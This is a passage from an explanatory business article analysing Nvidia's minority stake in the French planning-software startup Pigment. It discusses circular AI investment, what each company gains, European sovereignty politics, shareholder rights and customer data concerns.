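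Money from Pigment's customers matters more to Nvidia in the long run. When Unilever or Danone pays for AI credits, part of the money can reach Nvidia through the same chain every year, and neither company needs Nvidia's investment to pay its bills. Their spending is new demand from outside the AI industry, which critics of circular investment say is missing.

Pigment is more exposed to the problem as a buyer of AI. OpenAI has taken $30 billion from Nvidia, and model companies that raise money so easily can keep their prices low. If investors put in less money, OpenAI might charge more, and Pigment would have to raise its own prices or accept a lower gross margin, whether or not Nvidia invests in it.

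A purchasing agreement would strengthen the objection, but Stanciuc and 金融界 mention no supply contract, joint product or promise to use Nvidia's technology in their reports on the round. By contrast, Butcher notes that Riverlane, a quantum computing company that Nvidia named in London, had already worked with Nvidia on error correction. Pigment could also become a more direct customer by replacing OpenAI's models with open ones, which anyone can download and run. Pigment would then have to rent the hardware to run them, and much of that hardware is Nvidia's. Huang promoted open models in the speech in which he named Pigment.

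### What each company hopes to gain

Crespo called Nvidia's backing an important recognition for Pigment in a Bloomberg interview that Nacer summarizes. Nvidia is familiar to finance directors who have never heard of Pigment, and its name may also help with recruiting. The backing could be especially useful in Asia, where Pigment wants to expand. FrenchWeb lists Samsung, SK Group, Hyundai and Naver as Nvidia's partners in South Korea, all large enough to need planning software. An introduction from Nvidia might get Pigment a first meeting, but Pigment would still need a good enough product to win the contract.

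The recognition means less than it would have a few years ago because Nvidia now gives it to so many companies. Nvidia took part in 14 European funding rounds in 2025, twice as many as in 2024, and then named 13 companies in one week. Its publicity was also somewhat careless. Nvidia described Boltz, a drug discovery company on the British list, as based in London, but Butcher found that every funding database and the company's own launch coverage placed it in Boston. Nvidia's support is also weak evidence of a company's valuation. Doctolib was on the same French list, even though a sale of its existing shares in April had valued it 38% below its 2022 level.

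The investment appeals to Nvidia because it could widen business use of AI. In an undated post about its investments, Nvidia wrote that there "couldn't be a better time to support companies harnessing NVIDIA technologies". Programmers took up AI quickly, but 金融界 reports that companies like Pigment and Microsoft find it much harder to persuade ordinary office workers to use it. Crespo says this is because people struggle to adopt an AI system unless it understands plain language and is already connected to all their data. If Pigment can solve that problem for finance departments, more people will use AI models, and the companies running those models will need more chips.

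This benefit doesn't depend on Nvidia owning shares, since Pigment would be selling its agents anyway. The stake may therefore be partly political. FrenchWeb describes a pattern in which Huang starts from a government's ambition (economic diversification in Saudi Arabia, manufacturing in South Korea, sovereignty in Europe), brings in local partners and offers Nvidia's technology as the way to achieve it. Investing in four French startups costs Nvidia little and gives a French president something to welcome. Butcher is blunter and argues that the French and British investments all fit Nvidia's strategic direction. His best example is Foresight, whose software helps companies build data centers faster. Pigment's link to chip sales is much weaker, so goodwill and a possible financial return matter more as explanations.

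### An American supplier in a European round

Nvidia's presence in a round led by the Scaleup Europe Fund looks awkward given the fund's aims. Macron said that France and Nvidia shared a commitment to AI that serves national sovereignty. Dina is skeptical of that pitch, because a country that switches to open models still has to pay Nvidia for the hardware to run them.

Nvidia's minority stake would probably be too small to give it control of Pigment. A shareholder with 5% can't choose the company's suppliers or block a sale by voting. But small investors sometimes negotiate for more, such as a board seat, a veto over certain decisions or the right to match another buyer's offer. None of the reports on the round describes Nvidia's rights, which would matter more than whether it owns 3% or 5%.

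Nvidia's dealings with Hugging Face, a Franco-American platform for sharing AI models, are a reason not to dismiss the concern entirely. Nvidia invested in one of Hugging Face's funding rounds, according to Tech.eu's database, and is now buying the whole company, according to a headline on Lecourrier.vn's site. A small stake can give an investor a close view of a business it later wants to own. Pigment is a less natural target, because AI developers use Hugging Face to find and share the models that run on Nvidia's chips, while finance departments use Pigment to set budgets.

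Customers may worry that Nvidia could see their data, since Pigment holds their hiring plans, salaries and forecasts, and some of them buy from Nvidia or compete with it. Shareholders normally see a company's own accounts, not its customers' data, so Nvidia shouldn't learn what a customer such as Anthropic plans to spend next year. These customers could still reasonably ask Pigment to state in the contract that it won't share their data with Nvidia.

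Pigment would depend on American technology even without Nvidia's investment, because its suppliers would still buy Nvidia's chips. Varza said that Europe had for years discussed reducing its reliance on those chips, and that she knew of no new project to replace them that had resulted from Huang's departure.
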